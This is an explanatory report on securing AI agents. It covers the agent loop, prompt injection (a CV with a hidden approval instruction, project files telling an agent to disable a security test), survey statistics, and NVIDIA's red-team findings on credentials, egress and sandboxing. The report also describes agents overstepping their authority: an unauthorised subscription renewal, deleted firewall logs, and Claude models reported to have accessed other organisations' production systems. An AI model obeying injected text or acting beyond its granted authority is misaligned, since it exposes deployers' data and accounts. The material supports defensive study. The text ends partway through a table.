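# Why securing AI agents became a problem for every organisation that deploys them

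## What AI agents are and how three generations of them differ

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can take actions, often several in a row, towards a goal. A language model alone only produces text, but one connected to a mailbox, a customer database or a computer's command line can also send messages, change records or run programs. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and maintain servers. An organisation that puts an agent to work on its own data and systems is the agent's deployer, even if another company built the model, and a mistake or an attack puts the deployer's data and accounts at risk.

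In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list the parts of an agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Apart from the model, most of these are things IT departments have managed for decades. The new difficulty comes from connecting them, because text from any part can reach the model, and the model's output can trigger any of the tools.

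### The agent loop

The harness is the software that connects an agent's parts. It gives the model instructions, context and tools, and carries out the actions the model proposes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works as a loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents are built around the same loop.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model reads. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the agent's working folder, and the user's request. The harness sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool call, the harness performs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

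In Bolin's example, a developer wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The first prompt does not contain the README, so the model outputs a request to run a command that prints it. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt. In a later round, the model can output an edit for the harness to make. A single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls.

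The model never touches the file itself. It can affect the outside world only through the harness or a tool, so a check at that point can stop an action whatever the model has written. But the isolated environment that Codex provides covers only its own command-line tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, must provide their own safeguards.

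### An employee, a program and an agent meet a renewal

Invoice processing shows what the loop adds to ordinary automation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways of doing it. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything odd, and then pays it or asks about it. Conventional software applies fixed rules quickly and consistently, and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and continues when information is missing, which is why organisations want agents.

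Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and takes it to someone with the authority to approve it. The program stops because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and attempt the payment. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every technical check, even though nobody authorised the contract.

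In this example, there is no attacker and no component malfunctions. A payment system can check whether an account may pay a given vendor a given sum, but the agent's access to that system does not establish that the renewal was part of its job. OpenAI, which holds that the deployer remains responsible for the outcome, recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment. The agent can then pay routine invoices, but a person has to approve the renewal.

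### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

An outsider can deliberately cause the same kind of unauthorised act by writing something the agent will read. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although no authorised person gave it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey even though the recruiter regards the CV as data.

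Engineers fixed several versions of this problem in older technology. The telephone network once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how a redesign that became standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is the command and which part is only a value.

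David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no place to put such a fix. A database engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a model processes all text the same way, predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens so far. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, followed by whatever the last tool returned, so the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page end up in one sequence. Developers can label parts of the prompt, as Codex does by giving the items in its initial prompt roles that indicate how much weight each should have. They can also train models to prefer the labelled instructions. But this weighting doesn't guarantee that a model will follow those instructions, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that an attacker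 can phrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways.

Estimates of how much of the problem remains depend partly on how it is measured. In a public competition reported by NIST, the US standards institute, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives much lower figures for newer systems. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of two coding agents available in July 2026. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated check on their actions. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against those models was 0.09 per cent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded with an automated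 reviewer in place and 19.03 per cent with full access.

These results are compatible. The competition showed that many determined people could find at least one attack that worked on each model, while the evaluation measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, and Trajectory Labs had tuned that set against a model outside the test. Even zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and outsiders can make a great many attempts on an agent that reads a company's incoming mail. The odds have therefore improved a lot, at least for some models, but there is still no boundary like the one that parameterised queries provide. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

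An instruction injected into a model that only answers questions does little beyond corrupting the answer. A recruiter might act on a corrupted score, but can look at the CV first. NVIDIA, the chip maker, goes a little too far when it says, writing about its own software for confining agents, that a chatbot which keeps nothing between conversations "has no meaningful attack surface". An agent with tools can carry out an injected instruction without a person acting on its answer, and David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

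Willison, a software developer, says an agent is at risk of leaking data to a thief when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can write, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these closes that route to theft. But an assistant that reads incoming email, looks things up in company files and sends replies has all three, and it is hard to see how it could do its job without them.

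### The terms of confinement

No filter catches every injected instruction, so much of agent security involves limiting what an agent can do after an instruction gets through. The vocabulary for this work comes from ordinary computer security.

A credential is a password, key or token that gives anyone who holds it, including a thief, access to a system. Agents use credentials to log in to services and to each other. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that credentials are easiest to steal when organisations store them badly, share them among several agents or never change them.

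Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its present task needs. A cleaner's key, for example, opens the offices but not the safe. The agencies give everyday examples of breaking the rule, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess access also allows what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, where someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system.

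A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the software inside can reach. Web browsers use one to stop a page in one tab from reading a bank statement open in another. Egress control limits which outside network addresses a system may contact. Not every sandbox includes it, and without it, software that cannot damage the computer it runs on may still be able to post a confidential file on the internet.

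Blast radius is the harm an agent can still do within all the limits that its deployer enforces. Losing a master key, for example, has a larger blast radius than losing the key to one room. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read sensitive records, which might leak by some other permitted route. The deployer therefore has to restrict what the agent can read as well.

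A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust, so one compromised supplier can affect many customers. Each tool or add-on that a deployer connects to an agent adds another supplier to the chain.

OpenAI gives an example of how several of these limits work together. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the project's files contain instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Even if the agent complies, the project's rules block both changes, the agent can propose a fix but not merge it into the product, and egress control helps contain the attempt. The agent wastes some time, but nothing harmful reaches production.

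### Three generations

How much a deployer needs to limit an agent depends on the kind of agent, and those now in use fall roughly into three generations. A pre-coding agent, such as an office or customer-service assistant, searches documents or calls a fixed set of tools that its developer chose. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine or in a build system, the servers that turn source code into a finished product. An autonomous harness keeps an agent working for long periods without a person prompting each step, and usually gives it memory and access to several accounts.

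| | Pre-coding agent | Coding agent | Autonomous harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Documents, emails, support tickets, customers' messages | Source code, project files, web pages, error messages, output of commands | All of these, plus its own stored memory and messages from other agents |
| What it can do | Search, draft, call a fixed set of tools | Edit files, run commands, install packages, submit changes | Run unattended across several services, add new skills, start further agents |
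| Whose credentials it holds | The signed-in user's, or those of a service account | Often the developer's own, plus any keys within reach on the machine | Standing access to several accounts of a person or a company |
| How often a person approves | Sometimes before it sends or changes something, seldom before it reads | Anything from every command to the finished change only | Rarely: a person sets the goal and the policy, and handles exceptions |
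| What new risk it adds | Injected text can expose private data | A bad command can damage systems or enter software that others install | Harmful text can persist in memory, and errors can run on and spread with nobody watching |

The row on approval is the least settled. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides AI programming tools into six levels, from L0, where the tool suggests the next line and a person accepts or rejects it, to L5, where the agent starts maintenance work by itself under a general policy. In their view, security changes most at L3, where the agent begins to run commands and a flaw can affect the developer's machine, and at L4, where a person reviews only the finished result and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone looks. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same coding agent is at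 L2 when a developer approves each change and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

Even when a person approves each step, this can provide little protection. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 97 per cent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent once they had answered fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and it has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026.

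The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and most of the requests that real users approve are presumably harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests, so people do seem to read requests when they are rare and worth reading.

Autonomous harnesses differ from earlier agents mostly in how long they run and how much they remember. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of an always-on assistant, distinguishes such agents from stateless applications by their persistent memory and their links across systems. NVIDIA adds that they write code to give themselves new skills, start subagents that can inherit unintended permissions, and keep running after their owner has closed the laptop. Persistent memory allows an attack to take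 effect long after it is delivered. An agent may store an instruction from an email on Monday and act on it weeks later, when nobody connects the damage with that email.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes between agents that reason, agents that act and groups of agents that work together. It traces how a single error changes across these tiers, from a false statement to a wrong operation and then to misinformation that agents pass on to one another. The paper puts networks of agents in a separate tier, whereas the table above counts them as one feature of the autonomous harness.

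The generations overlap, and the older kinds remain in use beside the newer ones. Coding agents also have harnesses. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* treats the harness as one layer among several and names Claude Code and Codex as examples. The term "autonomous harness" therefore marks a difference of degree in how long an agent runs between prompts, how much it remembers and how many accounts it can use. A coding agent can work much like an autonomous harness for hours at a time. Anthropic describes one customer, the self-driving company Nuro, that runs research agents on Claude Code overnight and has finished code changes ready for its engineers to review in the morning.

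## How many organisations run agents, and how many report incidents

Estimates of the share of organisations that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths, but most of these estimates do not concern agents. Use of any AI includes an employee asking a chatbot to reword an email. Fewer organisations use agents, and presumably fewer still give agents access to production systems, the live systems that customers and staff depend on. The US Census Bureau measures use of any AI fairly well, but figures for agents come mostly from consultancies and software vendors, and the only measure of access to production systems is a rough proxy.

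### Any use of AI

In the United States, 25.0 per cent of business establishments use AI and 28.2 per cent expect to use it within six months, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis of the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions".

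Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked companies only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the answers before and after the change. In September 2025, about 12 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees said yes. Under the broader question, about 30 per cent did in February 2026 and 40.7 per cent did in October. The later rise looks real, but nobody knows how much of the earlier jump came from the new wording. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the form again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so the most recent respondents probably answered a question that used an unfamiliar term.

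*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, of which roughly 117,000 responded over the winter of 2025–26. The survey is valuable for its size, but the response rate was only about 10 per cent, and the businesses that responded may differ from those that did not. The two most common tasks for generative AI, neither of which requires an agent, were writing or editing, at 85 per cent, and searching for information or technical help, at 50 per cent.

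Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which presents McKinsey's annual survey, puts the share at 89 per cent. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on corporate spending data from the payments company Ramp.

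Company size explains some of the spread. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but 56.2 per cent of employment, according to Federal Reserve tables (2026) reported by the news site TechInformed. TechInformed uses this to reconcile an estimate that 18 per cent of firms use AI with an employment-weighted estimate of 78 per cent. But when Census researchers weighted their own data by employment, in a working paper with the same title as Bonney's (2026), their estimate rose only from 18 to 32 per cent. Something other than size must explain the rest of the gap, most likely who answers each survey and what exactly the researchers ask.

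### Agents, and agents with access to production

McKinsey's survey is the most useful one for agents because it defines them. Its definition, AI systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", is close to the one used here. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Another 17 per cent were piloting agents, 16 per cent were experimenting and 27 per cent had none. At smaller organisations, 22 per cent were scaling agents, barely changed from a year earlier, and 41 per cent had none.

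These figures describe McKinsey's 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, who are far from a cross-section of the economy. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36 per cent worked for organisations above the billion-dollar line. "Scaling" can also mean something quite modest. IT is the function with the most agents at scale, at 12 per cent of the organisations, compared with 11 per cent for knowledge management, 10 for software engineering and 3 for manufacturing.

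Other sources give similar figures. The security association ASIS reports a Ponemon Institute survey, published in March 2026, in which 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations had fully adopted agentic AI and 23 per cent said they had partly done so. Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security* draws on usage data from more than 500 customer environments and finds that about 18 per cent of accounts have moved to agentic designs. Usage data avoids the wishful answers that surveys can collect, but Snyk sells security tools to organisations that write software, and its data would probably miss an agent inside an email program.

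None of these sources gives the number of agents with access to production. The nearest proxy is McKinsey's "scaling", which describes how far a company has got with its plans rather than what its agents have permission to do. One company may give 10,000 employees an agent that only searches the staff handbook, while another may still call its agent a pilot when it holds an administrator's credential for the customer database. The share of large organisations whose agents can damage something that matters could therefore be higher or lower than 40 per cent.

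### Agents that nobody decided to adopt

Adoption surveys depend on someone in the organisation having decided to use agents and remembering that decision. But agents also arrive when a supplier adds one to software the organisation already pays for. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, forecast in August 2025 that 40 per cent of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. Later in the same press release, Gartner writes "up to 40%", which is a weaker prediction. The forecast counts applications, so it does not mean that 40 per cent of organisations will have agents.

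The share of companies that have software with an agent in it can be much larger than the share of applications that include one. To use invented numbers, if a company uses ten applications and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of including an agent, the chance that none of them does is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. Almost every such company would have software with an agent in it, even if nobody there had asked for one or switched it on. Gartner also warns of "agentwashing", the habit of calling an assistant an agent when it cannot operate independently, so some of the agents that suppliers advertise should not count.

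Employees also bring in agents themselves. A developer can connect a coding agent to the company's files in an afternoon, and staff installed the always-on assistant OpenClaw on their own initiative. These agents may not appear in purchasing records. The St. Louis Fed points out that Ramp's figures leave out free tools and AI features built into other software.

Surveys suggest that many organisations do not know about all the agents they run. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey from January 2026, 82 per cent of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Rubrik, a data-security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and only 23 per cent reported full visibility of the agents in their environments, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Rubrik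 thinks even that figure is probably too high.

Both results come from companies with something to sell, and "unknown" may mean only that one department had not told another. Still, they make any survey answer of "no agents" less reliable. The 27 per cent of McKinsey's large-company respondents who reported none could only report agents they knew about, so the true share of large companies without agents is probably lower.

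### Four surveys of incidents

Four surveys from 2026 measured security incidents involving agents. The best known is ServiceNow's, which Kelly (2026) reports in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*. An earlier survey, cited in Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026), also found 88 per cent. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers research by the software company Gravitee. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about both incidents and unknown agents.

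| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, October 2026 (Kelly) | Cybersecurity leaders; the figure is for UK firms | 88 per cent had an agent-related security incident in the past year | Software for governing agents and handling incidents |
| Earlier 2026 survey (Kodathala) | "Organizations", with no sample given | 88 per cent had a "confirmed or suspected" incident in the prior year | No sponsor given |
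| Gravitee, November 2026 (DIGIT) | Firms | Half had agent security incidents | Software for managing agents and the connections between programs |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 (The Paypers) | 418 IT and security professionals, online | Nearly two thirds had an agent-related incident in the past year | Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells identity security for agents |

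The two results of 88 per cent come from different questions put to different groups, so one should not be read as confirming the other. Kodathala gives the earlier figure in a single sentence, citing a news site, to explain why his authorisation tool is needed. That figure covers organisations in general and includes suspected incidents, whereas Kelly describes incidents that UK firms experienced.

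ServiceNow's result also cannot hold for UK firms in general. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms in four countries, including the United Kingdom, use AI of any kind, and only 73 per cent of McKinsey's billion-dollar organisations had even experimented with agents. Unless use of agents in Britain is far above both figures, 88 per cent of all firms cannot have had an incident with an agent of their own. ServiceNow polled cybersecurity leaders, and a firm that employs one is likely to be large, run many systems and have somebody watching them. The phrase "agent-related" may also include attacks by other people's agents, which can affect a firm that has none.

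### Who is asking, and what counts

The sponsors all have products for the problem their surveys describe. ServiceNow presents its AI Control Tower as a "control layer" for everything a company does with AI. CX Today's *ServiceNow moves to lock down enterprise AI agents with autonomous security portfolio* describes another ServiceNow product, which uses AI agents to investigate incidents. In the same poll, only 36 per cent of respondents said they could contain an incident in under 24 hours, and the other 64 per cent are natural customers for such a product. Rothman (2026), in *Ungoverned AI Agents Are Already Inside Your Clients’ Buildings*, presents the ServiceNow study to security installers and consultants as a chance to win new business.

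A survey can be accurate even if its sponsor has a commercial interest in the result. Vendors have a reason to ask about agents years before a statistical office does, and some see the damage first-hand. But the sponsor chooses the questions and can word them broadly. "Security incident" could cover both the theft of a customer database and an agent that got an error message when it tried to open a forbidden folder.

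In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 61 per cent of the organisations that reported incidents experienced data exposure and 43 per cent experienced operational disruption. Since nearly two thirds of all respondents reported an incident, about 40 per cent of the whole sample had data exposed. That figure is more informative than the overall incident rate, and quite alarming, although "exposure" might mean only that a colleague saw a file meant for someone else.

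An incident rate can depend more on whether it includes suspected incidents than on what attackers do. In an invented example, 100 organisations run agents. Ten confirmed an incident in the past year. Another 45 noticed something odd, such as an agent's account logging in at three in the morning, and never found out why. The remaining 45 noticed nothing. The confirmed rate is 10 per cent, but the rate for "confirmed or suspected" is 55 per cent. If a third of the odd events were real incidents, the true rate would be 25 per cent, which is far from both published rates.

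Many suspected incidents probably stay unresolved, because an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agent did cannot confirm or rule out an incident. The headline figure in Pogorelec (2026), *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, comes from a report by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor.

The number of agents also matters, because these surveys ask whether an organisation had at least one incident. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a minor incident in a year, independently of the others (these figures are also invented). The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The company would answer yes in most years, even though about 198 of its agents would cause no incident in a typical year. A rate near 88 per cent is therefore compatible with agents that rarely go wrong, provided the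 respondents run many of them.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

Survey respondents can report only the incidents they have detected, so surveys can miss some even if, as the evidence so far suggests, they overstate the problem. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production environments. One went undetected for months. If surveyed during that time, the affected organisation's security chief could have answered "no incidents" in good faith.

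There may be many more such cases. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, cites reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic may now be investigating breaches involving their agents, and that these could number in the tens of thousands. Experts she consulted think agents might be taking similar unsanctioned actions inside businesses without anyone there knowing. This is a possibility rather than a measurement, and a survey probably could not settle it, because the organisations with the worst monitoring would report the fewest incidents.

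The security company Cyera has catalogued 188 individual cases, but collections like this leave out incidents that nobody noticed or made public. They also cannot be used to calculate an incident rate without a count of the agents in use.

### What this means for "every organisation"

Most large companies have at least tried agents, and a security team that looks for unknown ones has a good chance of finding some. But three quarters of US establishments do not report using AI at all, so these figures do not show that every organisation runs agents, let alone that every organisation has had an incident with one. Between half and nearly nine tenths of the IT and security staff who answer surveys say that something went wrong in the past year. That is enough to reject the idea that incidents are confined to a few careless companies, but it does not show how likely a deployer is to lose data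 or money next year.

The narrower claim, that agents create a security problem for every organisation that deploys them, does not depend on an incident rate. A weakness can be widespread even if attackers have so far exploited it in only a few places. Testing the claim requires examining particular agents and how they failed, to see whether the same weaknesses appear across different products and deployers.

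## Nvidia: what a chip vendor found when it tested agents

NVIDIA makes chips, but it also has an AI Red Team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before criminals do. From August 2025 the company published what the team learned, first as advice and later alongside products that applied it. These publications cover several kinds of agent over more than a year and describe the faults that recurred. They come from a company that earns more when organisations run more agents.

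### Levels of autonomy

In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Lynch and Harang (2025) defined an agent as an AI application that either feeds a model's output into further requests to a model or acts as a user with authority that user has delegated. This definition is wider than the one used in this report, since a fixed chain of two model calls qualifies even if it never uses a tool.

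The two researchers then sorted applications by how predictable the data's path is. At level 0, a user sends a request and a model answers it. At level 1, several calls run in a fixed line, so the developer knows the path in advance. At level 2, the path branches but never loops back. The developer can draw every possible path, but the input decides which one the data takes. At level 3, the system contains loops, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

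Loops can give an agent too many possible paths to check one by one. A system with three two-way branches has at most eight paths, so each can be checked. An agent that picks one of five tools in each round of a loop has 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible sequences after ten rounds. Codex uses this kind of loop.

Lynch and Harang traced attacks on AI systems to a single design fault they called the "universal antipattern". A system takes in untrusted input, processes it with something an attacker can manipulate, such as a language model, and passes the result to a tool that acts on it. The CV with a hidden sentence would fit this pattern if the recruiter's system also sent the interview invitations.

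They drew three rules from it. Developers should design as if prompt injection will succeed. They should assume that an attacker can use anything the model can see. And once an agent has read something untrusted, they should distrust whatever it produces from that material, including summaries it passes to other agents. The last rule is demanding, because an agent that works through an inbox reads untrusted text all day. To apply it in practice, the speakers recommended in the talk tracking data from untrusted sources through the system and asking for more human approval when a sensitive action depends on that data.

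Little of this was new to security engineers, and the speakers didn't claim it was. In their view, "LLM-powered software is still software", and most AI vulnerabilities do damage only when combined with ordinary ones.

### Coding agents and the limits of approval

In January 2026 the team turned to coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a coding agent runs commands with the permissions of the developer who uses it. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in a project's files can therefore access whatever the developer can.

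The team considers three controls mandatory. The agent should connect only to known network addresses, and it should not write files outside its workspace, the folder that holds the current project. It should also never change a configuration file, even inside the workspace and even if the user agrees. Configuration files can hold standing instructions for the agent, lists of commands it may run, or commands that start automatically outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can loosen its own limits. An altered file in a shared project can also affect everyone who copies that project.

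The team wants the operating system to enforce these limits because a harness can inspect a command before running it but can't monitor any other program that the command starts. The operating system can, since every program has to go through it to open a file or a connection.

NVIDIA also worried about developers who approve requests without reading them, a habit that Anthropic's figures later confirmed. NVIDIA's solution is to make requests rare and never reuse an answer. The organisation bans some actions, and users cannot override the ban. Work inside the project folder needs no approval, except for changes to configuration files. A short list of exceptions allows specific things the agent needs, such as reading one particular key. The agent must ask every time it wants to do anything else, because a stored approval would also cover a later attack.

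The guidance lists risks that remain even with the mandatory controls. One is a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which many sandboxes share with the computer they are meant to protect. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and says the added delay is often modest compared with the model's response time. Another risk is the agent's access to secrets. In January, hiding secrets from the agent was only a recommended control, and the team did not discuss who should be able to instruct the agent. By the middle of the year, both had become main findings.

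### OpenShell

NVIDIA introduced software at its GTC conference in March 2026 that implements part of this advice. *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (Waters, 2026) describes a bundle of models, ready-made agent designs and OpenShell, an open-source runtime (the environment in which a program runs). NVIDIA also released NemoClaw, which packages the always-on assistant OpenClaw with OpenShell.

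Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the conference that agents inside a company's network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world. "Obviously, this can’t possibly be allowed," he added, VentureBeat reported. Two of these abilities are also among Willison's three conditions for data theft, but Willison's third is reading what outsiders write, not running code.

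Whoever deploys an agent in OpenShell writes a policy in YAML, a plain text format that an auditor can follow without being a programmer. OpenShell blocks anything the policy does not allow. According to Trend Micro, a security company, OpenShell relies on Landlock, a security module of the Linux kernel, and makes its decisions outside the agent's process. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, a supervisor beside each sandbox checks outgoing requests, while controls in the kernel restrict files and processes.

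Suppose a policy lets an agent read a folder of support tickets and contact the ticketing service, and nothing else. If a malicious ticket tricks the agent into trying to open the payroll folder, the kernel blocks it, and the supervisor blocks any attempt to send the tickets to an unknown address. Both controls work without identifying the ticket as malicious, which nobody can do reliably.

OpenShell also encloses more than Codex's sandbox does, because the harness starts inside OpenShell, along with its plugins and the tools that the model directs. Each subagent gets its own runtime, with a limit on its permissions. NVIDIA considers it a mistake to offer the runtime as a tool that a running harness can call, because an agent could then act without calling it.

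### Four failures that kept recurring

Over six months ending in mid-2026, NVIDIA's Red Team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the agents the team could exploit typically had the same faults, whatever framework or harness they used.

The most common fault was a lack of access control on the agent itself. The team found agents that held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. For example, if a finance manager connects an agent to the company's accounts and to the office chat, a colleague who has no right to open the accounts can ask the agent about them. This is the confused deputy problem from the agencies' firewall example. The team could often also collect the credentials and use them outside the agent. NVIDIA recommends that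 each agent respond only to named users, and that its permissions match those of the person asking. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test, which is decent evidence that this works.

NVIDIA rates arbitrary code execution as the highest-impact risk. Many harnesses give the agent a command line because one general tool saves the developer from building dozens of special ones. But anyone who can influence the model's output may then be able to run commands on the machine, steal data from it, or leave behind something that keeps working after the conversation ends. Removing the command line does not always prevent this, because an agent that can write files may write one that another program later runs.

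NVIDIA therefore advises deployers to avoid command-line tools where they can and to let the agent write files only to a folder whose contents are never executed. If an agent needs a command line, NVIDIA recommends allowing only a short list of commands and running them in an isolated environment. A coding agent usually has to run the code it writes to test it, so its deployer depends heavily on that isolation.

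Without egress control, the team could send data out and open a direct connection into the agent's environment, where it could work without going through the agent. Egress control did not stop the team entirely, but it made the team do every step through the agent, which was slower and gave less reliable results. Sometimes the agent began refusing requests and the team had to start a new session. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only those that the task requires. The controls should sit at every network boundary the agent touches, where the agent cannot change them.

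The last item on the list was secrets that the agent could read. Agents need keys and tokens to work, and developers commonly store these as plain text in the program's environment. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent that runs commands can also read the secrets and may repeat them. In some tests, egress controls blocked outbound network traffic, yet the team still obtained credentials because the agent disclosed them in the chat. Deployers cannot block the chat, because people use it to talk to the agent.

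NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate manager that releases them only to the process that needs them. When an agent has to post an invoice, for example, the program that does the posting can add the key without exposing it to the model. Where a task does require a credential, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived token that covers only that task and stops working when the task is done.

Many deployers had instead relied on instructions telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The Red Team found both unreliable. NVIDIA grants that the newest models are harder to manipulate and recommends them as judges, but it expects an attacker with enough time and skill to defeat nearly all of them. The very low attack success rates that Trajectory Labs measured are compatible with that expectation, since a red team, unlike a fixed set of attacks, can change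 its approach after each refusal.

### Guiding an agent and limiting it

In *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, published the same summer, NVIDIA drew on this experience to distinguish two kinds of control. Behavioural controls, such as prompts, the safeguards trained into a model and the logic of the harness, guide what an agent tries to do. Infrastructure controls, such as permissions, network rules and sandboxes, limit what the agent can do, whatever it tries. NVIDIA says that both are necessary but only infrastructure controls are "authoritative".

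NVIDIA gives two reasons not to rely on the harness to enforce a firm limit. Some harnesses let users replace almost any part of them, and software designed to be modified cannot reliably protect its rules from modification. Harness rules also rest on assumptions about how the model will behave, which go out of date when a better model arrives. Infrastructure should produce the same result whenever the policy and the state of the system are the same.

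The distinction leaves a limited role for models that watch other models. Under NVIDIA's rule, a sign of danger, such as an unusual pattern of requests, may reduce an agent's authority but must never increase it. A false alarm therefore removes some of the agent's access for a while, and the ordinary limits still hold if the watching model misses an attack.

Infrastructure controls depend on a policy that somebody has to write, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the policy can be wrong even when the enforcement works perfectly. The rules in OpenAI's invoice example would still let the unauthorised renewal through. Within the limits a policy sets, a lot still depends on the model's judgement and on the people who check its work, so I would not assume that "authoritative" controls are sufficient.

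How strict the limits should be depends on the work. NVIDIA sorts workloads into four profiles by how much authority the agent has, how much harm it could do and how likely adversarial behaviour is.

| Profile | Typical work | Controls that NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Writing code before release, with disposable data | No production credentials, a restricted network, a recording of the session |
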